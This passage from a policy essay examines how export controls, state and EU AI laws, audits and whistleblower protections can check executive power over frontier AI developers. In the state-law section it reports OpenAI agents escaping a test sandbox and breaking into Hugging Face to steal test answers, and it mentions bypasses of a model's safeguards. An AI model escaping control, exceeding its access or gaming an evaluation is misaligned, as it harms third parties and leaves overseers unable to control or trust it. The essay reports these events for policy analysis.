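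Anthropic would have faced an even worse precedent in San Francisco, where it has its headquarters. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), a case about computer files for 3D-printed guns, the Ninth Circuit held that the exemption preserved the government's sovereign immunity, so the states could not bring their challenge at all.

Anthropic could still have argued that the government was punishing it for its speech, because courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress has barred constitutional claims. In March, Anthropic had used that argument to persuade a judge to suspend some of the Pentagon's penalties. But in June the government could point to an actual security report, and Anthropic would have needed months to prove that the report was a pretext.

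The exemption has a serious purpose, since export decisions often rest on intelligence that the government cannot reveal, and goods can leave the country during a delay of a few weeks. The exemption is also much older than this administration. An appendix to a National Academies report on an earlier export statute describes a similar one, but argues that courts could review more export decisions without harming national security if they stayed out of political questions.

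No judge ruled on the June letter, so the department can use the same legal theory again. Anthropic complied and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

### Security or retaliation

Sacks, giving the government's account, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly used export controls after it refused. Kessler told the House that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

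Anthropic called the weakness minor. It tested several other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. If the tests were fair, shutting down Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from foreign spies. Officials could reasonably reply that they cared less about the one flaw than about what else a user might get from Mythos 5's underlying model once its safeguards started to fail.

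Other evidence points towards retaliation. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had been fighting Anthropic since February, publicly celebrated the order. But the department withdrew the controls within three weeks, after a technical fix, which a government trying to ruin Anthropic would have been unlikely to do. The request to OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the Pentagon, also suggests that officials were worried about hacking in general. Officials probably had a sincere concern and acted on it faster because they already distrusted Anthropic.

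The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, strongly opposes the administration's approach but concedes that the action "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to the lack of public rules. Without them, it argues, officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or make a model's release depend on how it answers political questions.

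The libertarian Cato Institute reaches a similar conclusion, although it opposes licensing AI in principle. It also dislikes drug approval, but considers the informal June process worse. A drug regulator has to decide on technical grounds, give reasons and hear appeals, whereas nobody outside the government knows why it considered Fable 5 too dangerous to release and then safe enough to restore.

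### Rules for a safer licence

A licensing statute would help only if it limited what the executive could do. By default, licensing gives the executive a way to punish a developer, because the developer needs a new licence for each model. Published criteria reduce this risk, because outsiders can compare how the licensing office treats similar models. Anthropic has proposed scoring each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on four points: how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first point. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so a regulator should check whether it favours these companies.

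Written reasons would have made the June letter easier to judge. Congress could require them within, for example, three days, with a classified annex for secret evidence. But an executive that ignores court rulings might also ignore this duty, so it would be better for the statute to cancel any restriction that still lacks written reasons at the deadline. A developer could then restore its model, and the government would have to persuade a court to punish the developer. Because the executive would need the court's help, this design passes the defiance test better than a right to sue. The protection is still imperfect, because breaking export rules can be a crime and few company directors would risk prison on their own judgment that a restriction had lapsed.

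Courts could review export orders quickly only if Congress restored the powers that the export statute takes from them. Judges would need access to secret evidence and technical advice, and might have only days to decide. Some would wrongly block orders or wrongly uphold them, and many would still defer to the government.

Emergency orders need an end date. A federal judge's temporary restraining order issued without hearing the other side normally lasts at most 14 days, with one extension for good cause. Under the same rule, without an extension, the June letter would have lapsed on 26 June, four days before the department accepted Anthropic's new safeguards. If the danger had been real, those four days could have mattered. The statute would also have to stop officials from reissuing an order on the same facts.

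Deadlines raise a harder problem, because the law has to determine what happens when the regulator misses one. American drug law allows some activities by default and blocks others. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the regulator objects, but it may not sell the drug until the regulator approves it.

Suppose a regulator misses its deadline for a model that has a probability *d* of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model does harm *H*, and withholding a safe one costs *B*. Automatic approval has an expected cost of *d* × *H*, and automatic refusal has an expected cost of (1 − *d*) × *B*. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, refusal is the better default only when *H* is more than 99 times *B*. If withholding a safe model costs $2 billion, refusal is better only when the harm exceeds $198 billion. The NotPetya attack of 2017, often called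 the costliest cyberattack in history, did about $10 billion of damage. A pandemic that began with an engineered virus could cost trillions.

This calculation assumes that the executive misses deadlines only by accident. It can also miss one on purpose, and what it gains depends on what happens by default once the deadline passes.

| What the executive wants | Approval if the regulator does nothing | Refusal if the regulator does nothing |
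| --- | --- | --- |
| To hurt a developer | It must refuse openly and defend its reasons | It can leave the application unanswered |
| To help a developer, or to avoid regulating | It can let a dangerous model through by waiting | It must approve openly and answer for the result |

Automatic approval protects developers well, even against an executive that ignores courts, because a developer can release its model without anyone's cooperation. But it leaves the public poorly protected if the regulator is understaffed or the president dislikes regulation.

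Neither default helps much if the executive can turn to another law, as it did in June. A licensing statute would have to be the only legal way to restrict a model's release inside the United States, apart from a short-term emergency power. That would leave the government somewhat less flexibility to respond to a danger that Congress did not foresee.

Congress could also make what happens when the regulator doesn't act depend on a model's risk. Models below a published capability threshold could be released unless the regulator objected within 30 days. Models above it would need approval, but if the regulator had not decided after 60 days, a judge would decide on the evidence. This would limit how long a president could block a company by doing nothing, and it would keep the most dangerous models from being released merely because the regulator was short of staff. But whoever decides which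 models cross the threshold would hold much of the power, and under the June order that is the director of the NSA, whom the president can replace.

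## State and European AI laws under federal pressure

State attorneys general and the European Commission, unlike the director of the NSA, do not work for the US president. They can make a frontier developer publish its safety plans, and seek or impose penalties if it refuses, without federal help. A president who objects must get their rules overturned or penalize those who enforce or obey them, and the Trump administration has tried both.

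### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American law on frontier AI. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to the National Law Review, large developers must also assess the risks of using their models internally and send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months. Without these summaries, the state might learn nothing about a model until its release.

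New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It requires the same frameworks as California's law and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York is creating an office that can write further rules, so the state could tighten its requirements without a new statute.

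| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who enforces the law | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million at first, then $3 million |

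Neither law lets private citizens sue over a violation. If California's attorney general does nothing, a developer that ignores SB 53 faces no penalty. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without following its own safety commitments (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI disputed the claim, and the group could not take it to court.

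That summer, the reporting rules did not cover a more serious incident. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, when the models escaped the test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, to steal the answers to the test. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local. A state official told a legislative hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report to the state. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 mainly covers incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

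The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident reportable. That is sensible for an ordinary data breach, but a frontier AI law should surely cover hundreds of agents escaping their developer's control. This gap came from California's own lawmaking, not from the president. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill in 2024, and legislators softened the next one to overcome industry opposition. They also dropped the first bill's mandatory outside audits. Illinois and Connecticut have since passed laws on outside audits.

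### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

California and Delaware also had power over OpenAI through charity law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a Delaware charter and a San Francisco headquarters, and each state's attorney general can go to court to protect a charity's assets. When OpenAI restructured its business as a more conventional for-profit company in October 2025, it needed both officials to allow the plan, and they did so in return for a set of commitments.

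The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's safety and security committee can stop a model's release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI also agreed to notify the attorneys general before major governance changes. The California agreement is binding, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report.

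A state court could therefore order OpenAI to keep the committee and respect its powers, but could not easily order the committee to find a particular model too dangerous. The committee's members come from the Foundation's board, and at the time of the restructuring nearly all of that board also sat on the company's board. The committee was in place when the agents attacked Hugging Face. The agreements also bind only OpenAI, and only because it started as a charity. Their main advantage is that they do not rest on any AI law, so a federal statute overriding state AI laws would probably not affect them.

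In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes two broader laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper oversight even though it knew they were dangerous, and misled the public about its safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that OpenAI is also accused of obstructing the state's investigation. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

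No judge has yet tested these claims. But according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53's reporting rules do not seem to have produced that information. The Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants a court to order changes at OpenAI. Such an order would probably affect the company more than a $1 million fine.

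### The federal campaign against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* notes that the order does not itself override any state law. Under the Constitution a valid federal law displaces a conflicting state law, but a president's instructions to his agencies are not a law. Congress could pass one, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The order instead told agencies to put pressure on states through lawsuits, federal grants and their own interpretations of existing law.

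The Justice Department created an AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. The department joined the suit two weeks later and argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first federal challenge to a state AI law since the order. Colorado then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the judge had decided whether to suspend it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

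The judge never had to decide, because in May Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker law that relies mostly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

This is the campaign's clearest success, but Colorado might have changed the law anyway. Polis had reservations when he signed the original in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it once. The department's argument is also weaker against SB 53, because a duty to publish safety plans raises no obvious equal protection question. A developer would have a stronger argument that forced disclosure violates its freedom of speech.

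The order's financial threat concerns a $42.45 billion broadband programme that Congress created in 2021. The Commerce Department expected to have $21 billion left after approving every state's construction plan, and the order makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for that money. In early September 2026 the department had still not named those states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*. *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the department said more guidance was not coming right away. The delay may suit the administration, because until the states are named, the threat worries every state that is considering an AI law, and a state that hasn't been named has little to challenge in court.

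California has roughly $440 million at risk, the difference between the about $1.86 billion that the programme's formula allotted the state and its construction grant of $1.42 billion. That is small relative to the state's annual budget of around $320 billion. Losing this funding would do more harm to a poor rural state.

A separate condition on the construction grant shows how such terms can work, though it concerns internet providers rather than AI. To get its $1.42 billion, California had to promise not to enforce its broadband laws against any provider that received the money. The promise would last 14 years and cover laws the state had not yet passed, according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026). California took the money in November but told the Commerce Department in a letter that the terms were vague and did not override state law.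 The administration gave the letter little weight, according to *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026).

California's complaint about vagueness has a legal purpose, because the Supreme Court has long required Congress to state the conditions on its grants clearly, so that states know what they are accepting. An agency that adds a condition years after Congress approved the money has a weaker legal case. But a state that spends the money and then enforces its law risks a demand for repayment, so it may decide not to enforce the law while the dispute continues.

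In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission joined the campaign, two days after the Supreme Court held that the president could dismiss the commission's members at will. It asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law. A judge would decide that question independently, but a cautious state legislator might act on the commission's view before a court rules.

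The administration has also asked Congress for a statute. On 20 March the White House proposed a single national standard, and in June a bipartisan House draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In November, however, Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws survive. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a statute on the White House's terms less likely.

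A year after Trump signed the order, the campaign had apparently not won any court rulings against state AI laws. California kept SB 53. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, approved the RAISE Act eight days after the order, but only after legislators agreed to weaken it. Their original version allowed penalties of up to $30 million and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but AI companies and investors had been lobbying against the bill for months.

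### Punishing a state, or a company that obeys it

State enforcement holds up well even if the federal executive defies court orders. If a California court fines a developer, the state can collect from the company's bank accounts without federal help. If the president sues to overturn SB 53 and loses, the law stays in force and he has no ruling to carry out. Grants are the exception, because a state that wins a case about withheld money still needs a federal agency to pay it, and agencies have delayed such payments before.

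The president could also shield a developer from state law. The Defense Production Act, which Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, protects companies from damages and penalties for acts that result from complying with an order under it. A president could try to use such an order to protect conduct that a state forbids. Classification could shield a developer less openly, because the developer could not lawfully send the results of the government's secret hacking tests to the Office of Emergency Services. A court might reject an order written only to defeat state law, but judges give the executive considerable latitude on national security.

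State laws do less well on the punishment test. Nothing in SB 53 stops a federal department from cancelling a developer's contracts because it cooperates with California. An honest incident report could give the Commerce Department grounds for another export letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June.

A state law helps with the coordination problem that the law firms faced in 2025. A developer that keeps a voluntary safety promise may lose business to a rival that drops it. When California requires the same disclosure from every large developer, none of them can profit by yielding to federal pressure, and each can tell the White House that it had no choice. If a president punished only one of them for obeying, he would also find it harder to deny singling it out.

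Federal funds cover about a third of state spending, so a president can threaten to withhold far more than broadband grants. The Supreme Court limited such threats in 2012, when it held that Congress could not make states expand Medicaid by threatening to take away all their Medicaid money. Smaller threats remain lawful if Congress authorises them clearly.

### The case for one national rule

In the Department of Justice memo creating the task force, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the Attorney General warns of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that would be particularly hard on start-ups. Colorado's original law supports this concern because it also covered many businesses that merely used AI. The argument is weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act because their main duties apply only to very large companies, and a developer can use largely the same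 framework for both states. According to Davis Polk, New York's office can also accept federal rules as an alternative for incident reporting. Compliance costs would rise if ten more states each added their own tests and deadlines.

State AI laws also face a democratic objection. Developers generally sell the same model nationwide, so a California safety rule can affect people in Texas who have no vote there. The Supreme Court has tolerated such effects. In 2023 it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork came from farms in other states. That ruling makes it harder for the task force to argue that state AI laws burden interstate commerce, but it doesn't resolve the democratic objection.

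National security is a better reason for federal control. The federal government has the intelligence agencies and the classified tests, and it deals with China. California's emergency office has no such resources or role, so it is poorly placed to decide whether a model could help a foreign army. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California who opposed the bill Newsom vetoed, told Mission Local after the Hugging Face attack that federal regulation was still better and called for an AI safety institute.

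State officials can abuse their powers too. In 2025 Missouri's Republican attorney general demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Trump poorly among recent presidents on antisemitism. He argued that the answers misled consumers. Bonta's case against OpenAI concerns cyberattacks and is much more serious, but it also relies partly on a broad law against deceptive business practices. Spreading enforcement among fifty attorneys general protects against a hostile president, but it also gives each of them the chance to harass a developer. Any one of them can do less damage than a president could, and a company can still defend itself in court.

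These arguments are reasons to prefer a good federal law to state laws, but not to remove state laws before a federal law exists. Removing them early would leave the country with only voluntary commitments and whatever the president chose to impose.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them, give information to businesses that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

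A code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Under the code, developers should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if no one is hurt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but all five companies must comply with the Act.

The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million, or 600 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. European courts can enforce the fine against the company's assets in Europe, so the Commission doesn't need help from American officials.

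The Commission works slowly, however. Its December 2025 fine of €120 million against Musk's social network X, under the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms), took two years. A first fine under the AI Act may take as long. The Act does not require approval before release, so a developer can keep selling its model until the Commission acts.

The EU has already softened another part of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to sixteen months. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to a delay. The Commission said it proposed the delay because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had also asked for a pause. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on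 schedule.

### Tariffs, visas and export law

The Trump administration had objected to those duties as well. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the draft code of practice. That August Trump threatened "substantial" new tariffs, and limits on chip exports, against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped create both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The department accused them of pressing American platforms to censor speech, so the bans concerned online content rather than AI. But the bans also gave the Commission's current staff reason to fear losing access to the United States if they enforced rules against American companies.

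The administration has some reasonable complaints. Most leading models outside China come from American companies, so European rules fall mainly on them. Fines based on worldwide revenue also count money earned outside Europe. The Commission replies that its rules apply to everyone who sells in the EU, and that they must follow local law there, as European carmakers do in the United States.

It is hard to tell how much the pressure has achieved. The EU kept the code and the enforcement date. In September 2025 the Commission reportedly held back a competition fine against Google over fears about trade talks, but issued it within days, at €2.95 billion. Trump immediately threatened a trade investigation. The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling removed his quickest way to carry out such threats, but another law still allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices after an investigation.

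The AI Act passes the defiance test in that it works the same way whether or not a US president obeys American judges. But it depends on the European Commission, a political executive with a trade policy to protect. The Commission released money to Hungary when it needed Viktor Orbán's cooperation, and it might likewise choose not to open an AI case. A 2023 law lets the EU retaliate against economic coercion, but the EU relies on the United States for defence and advanced chips, so retaliation could do it more harm than good.

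US export law could obstruct enforcement more directly. The AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model to test it. The Commission's testers are foreigners, so the June order on Fable 5 covered them too. A similar order aimed at Europe would force a developer to break either American or European law while it sold the model in both places. The developer would probably withdraw the model from Europe, leaving the Commission with little power over it. Europeans would still face some of the risk, because a model can attack computers in countries where it isn't sold. According to California's complaint, the systems that OpenAI's escaped agents reached included foreign government databases of sensitive health information.

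## Auditors, whistleblowers and private lawsuits

The European Commission and the American states are also governments, and each can find reasons not to act against a developer, while private people have different motives. Outside auditors can check a developer's safety practices, employees can report what the company wants to hide, and people harmed by a model can sue for damages. The president cannot dismiss any of them, but he can ignore what they find and sometimes make their work harder.

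### Audits in Illinois and Connecticut

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act's strictest duties apply to the same large developers as California's law. From January 2028, each must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A developer that skips the audit can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

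The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, lets the developer choose and pay its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, but it can forbid copying and note-taking.

The audit measures a developer's compliance, not how dangerous its models are. The act requires a developer to write and follow a safety framework but lets it set its own risk thresholds, so a company with lax thresholds could release a dangerous model and still get a clean report. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so an auditor has no duty to examine how the Pentagon uses a model.

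The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) creates a voluntary pilot, running from July 2027 to June 2030, in which the state may approve up to five private verification organisations. Each proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it. A developer whose model passes can use the result as evidence if it is sued over an injury or property damage of the kind the organisation checked for. It can't use the result against the attorney general, and it can't use it at all if it acted recklessly, misled the organisation or ignored a correction the organisation required.

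Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had earlier proposed a more ambitious version called a regulatory market. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license competing private regulators to achieve them, and every developer would have to hire one. Wilf-Townsend says the usual case for such schemes is that private bodies can pay enough to hire scarce technical experts and can change their tests quickly, whereas agencies have civil service pay scales and take years to write a rule.

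### Why auditors are harder to remove

Wilf-Townsend also argues that, since the Slaughter ruling, a private auditor may be better insulated from the president than the head of a federal agency, because the president cannot fire the auditor's leaders "by letter on a Friday evening". A law could also require a formal process before the government ended an auditor's contract. Politicians would then intervene only occasionally, such as when a licence came up for review. Published audits would help outsiders judge the government's claims about a model, which they could hardly do in the Fable 5 dispute. Wilf-Townsend does not expect full independence, and warns that a badly designed private system could easily be worse than a good public agency.

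An auditor's independence depends heavily on who can cancel its approval and on what grounds. Connecticut's consumer protection commissioner can do so on deciding that keeping the organisation in the pilot "would not be in the public interest", a standard broad enough to allow removal almost at will. The commissioner works for a governor, but a federal law with the same clause would give a cabinet secretary similar power over every auditor in the country.

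Freedman wants private testers to measure AI systems and elected officials to decide what to do about them, which raises a related problem. Testers would report to CAISI, and one that lost its independence would lose its accreditation. If CAISI judges whether a tester is still independent, that decision belongs to people who answer to the Commerce Secretary. A state agency would be a safer choice.

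### What happened in Gujarat

Freedman expects competition to reward the testers that are best at finding risks. Evidence from India suggests competition can do the opposite when companies choose their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator.

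Under the rules, an auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for filing a false report. But plants and auditors said an audit could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the cost of taking the measurements. Some auditors had presumably not taken them.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half the plants carried on as before. For the others, the experiment changed four things:

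1. Chance decided which auditor each plant had to use.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant. Plants in the comparison group reported paying about 24,000 on average.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

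Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to make such a false report. Firms that audited plants in both groups at once also reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from more honest auditors. Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

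The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment or central payment achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Surprise checks do little if plants can still pick an auditor known for leniency, and assigning auditors at random doesn't help much if the fee doesn't cover the work.

AI auditors could face stronger pressure to be lenient. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an auditor that loses one client may lose a fifth of its market. Leniency would also be harder to catch, because two competent teams could honestly disagree about how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon, whereas a second engineer can measure the same chimney with the same equipment.

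Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the findings, but a developer can still rehire a lenient auditor the next year. The state already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the act. It could raise that charge to pay auditors from a common fund, and assign them by lot. A public draw would leave officials little room to favour anyone. Someone would still have to act on bad reports, because the plants in Gujarat cleaned up under a regulator that reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters.

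### Constitutional limits and unwelcome findings

A stronger private regulator would probably face a court challenge. By August 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, were among those who favoured an AI regulator modelled on FINRA. FINRA is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

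In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA is unconstitutional. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president appoints senior federal officers with the Senate's consent, and Congress can provide a simpler process for junior ones. FINRA's staff enforce federal law without having been appointed in either way. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has made the same argument in a case about FINRA.

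Wilf-Townsend notes some signs that courts may revive a related objection, the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits Congress's power to give government authority to private bodies. In 2025, however, the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to a telephone and internet subsidy scheme in which a private company calculates the charges, partly because a federal agency makes the final decision.

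Federal courts would therefore probably accept private auditors who only measure and report, but might reject auditors who could block a model's release. A private body with that much power would have to answer to a federal agency, whose leaders the president can now dismiss, so under federal law it probably could not be independent of the president. The Appointments Clause covers only federal offices, so it does not restrict Illinois.

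An auditor that cannot enforce its findings needs somebody else to act on them. A clean audit of Fable 5 would not have stopped Lutnick's order, because nothing in export law required him to consult one. A president friendly to a developer could also ignore a damning audit. The executive also controls security clearances, which auditors may need in order to test for weapons risks.

State officials and private plaintiffs can still use a published audit report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns developers that audit findings may become evidence against them in enforcement cases and lawsuits. Audits can therefore have some force without the president's help, but developers also have another reason to prefer lenient auditors.

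### The whistleblower's 180 days

A developer's staff see its work every day, not just during an annual audit. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Chuck Grassley and five cosponsors from both parties, would bar companies from punishing workers who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses, or a failure to respond properly to a serious danger. It would protect reports made to a regulator, Congress, or a manager with the authority to act.

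A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue the employer in federal court and ask for a jury trial. A worker who won would get the job back, double the lost pay, and compensation for other losses. The employer could not use an employment contract to force the dispute into private arbitration.

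If a developer fired an engineer for telling a senator's office about a dangerous model, the engineer would probably have 90 days to file a complaint, because the bill uses the procedure from an aviation law with that deadline. The table counts days from the complaint.

| Day | The department stalls | The department quickly rejects the complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The engineer files the complaint | The engineer files the complaint |
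| 30 | Nothing happens | Investigators reject it |
| 60 | Nothing happens | The engineer's time to request a hearing runs out |
| 180 | The engineer can sue | The engineer can sue only if the case is still open |

Asterisk, which recommends the bill, concedes that a hostile department could defeat this route with a rushed denial before day 180. That would be harder than it sounds, because the first denial may not be final. Under a similar law, a complaint can go through three stages (OSHA 2025): an investigation by OSHA, the Labor Department agency that handles such complaints; a new hearing before an administrative judge; and review by a board that acts for the Labor Secretary. An investigator's rejection becomes final only if the worker does not ask for a hearing in time.

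A determined department could still rush a case through all three stages within six months and deny it. The engineer could then go to a federal appeals court, but its judges would mostly defer to the department's findings, and there would be no jury. Congress could fix this by allowing a full trial after a denial as well as after a delay.

Narrow interpretation may be a bigger danger than haste. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 2002 law that protects people who report corporate fraud. The senators who wrote its whistleblower section said the Labor Department's narrow readings led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many of those workers lost because they worked for a subsidiary of the company the law covered, and Congress had to amend the law in 2010.

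Gitau and colleagues support the AI bill but see similar loopholes in it. The bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, so a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. It would not cover someone who reported a breach of a state AI law such as SB 53, unless the conduct also broke federal law or posed a serious danger. It also omits the staff of outside evaluation groups, who may see a model's most worrying results before its release. An auditor's employee who reported a developer could therefore lose access to the developer's models and have no claim against the company.

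The bill also protects only "lawful" disclosures. If the government had classified the test results, an engineer who gave them to a journalist could be prosecuted instead of receiving double pay. Even an engineer with a perfect case would go at least six months without a salary before suing, and the company could release the model in the meantime.

PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* shows the bill still in a Senate committee in mid-July 2026, fourteen months after Grassley introduced it. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a section on AI whistleblowers, so Congress could still take up the idea as part of a larger bill.

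State laws offer some protection in the meantime. The Illinois act forbids retaliation against safety staff who report to the state. Connecticut's new law has a similar ban, but its maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, a trivial sum for a frontier developer.

### Suing for damages

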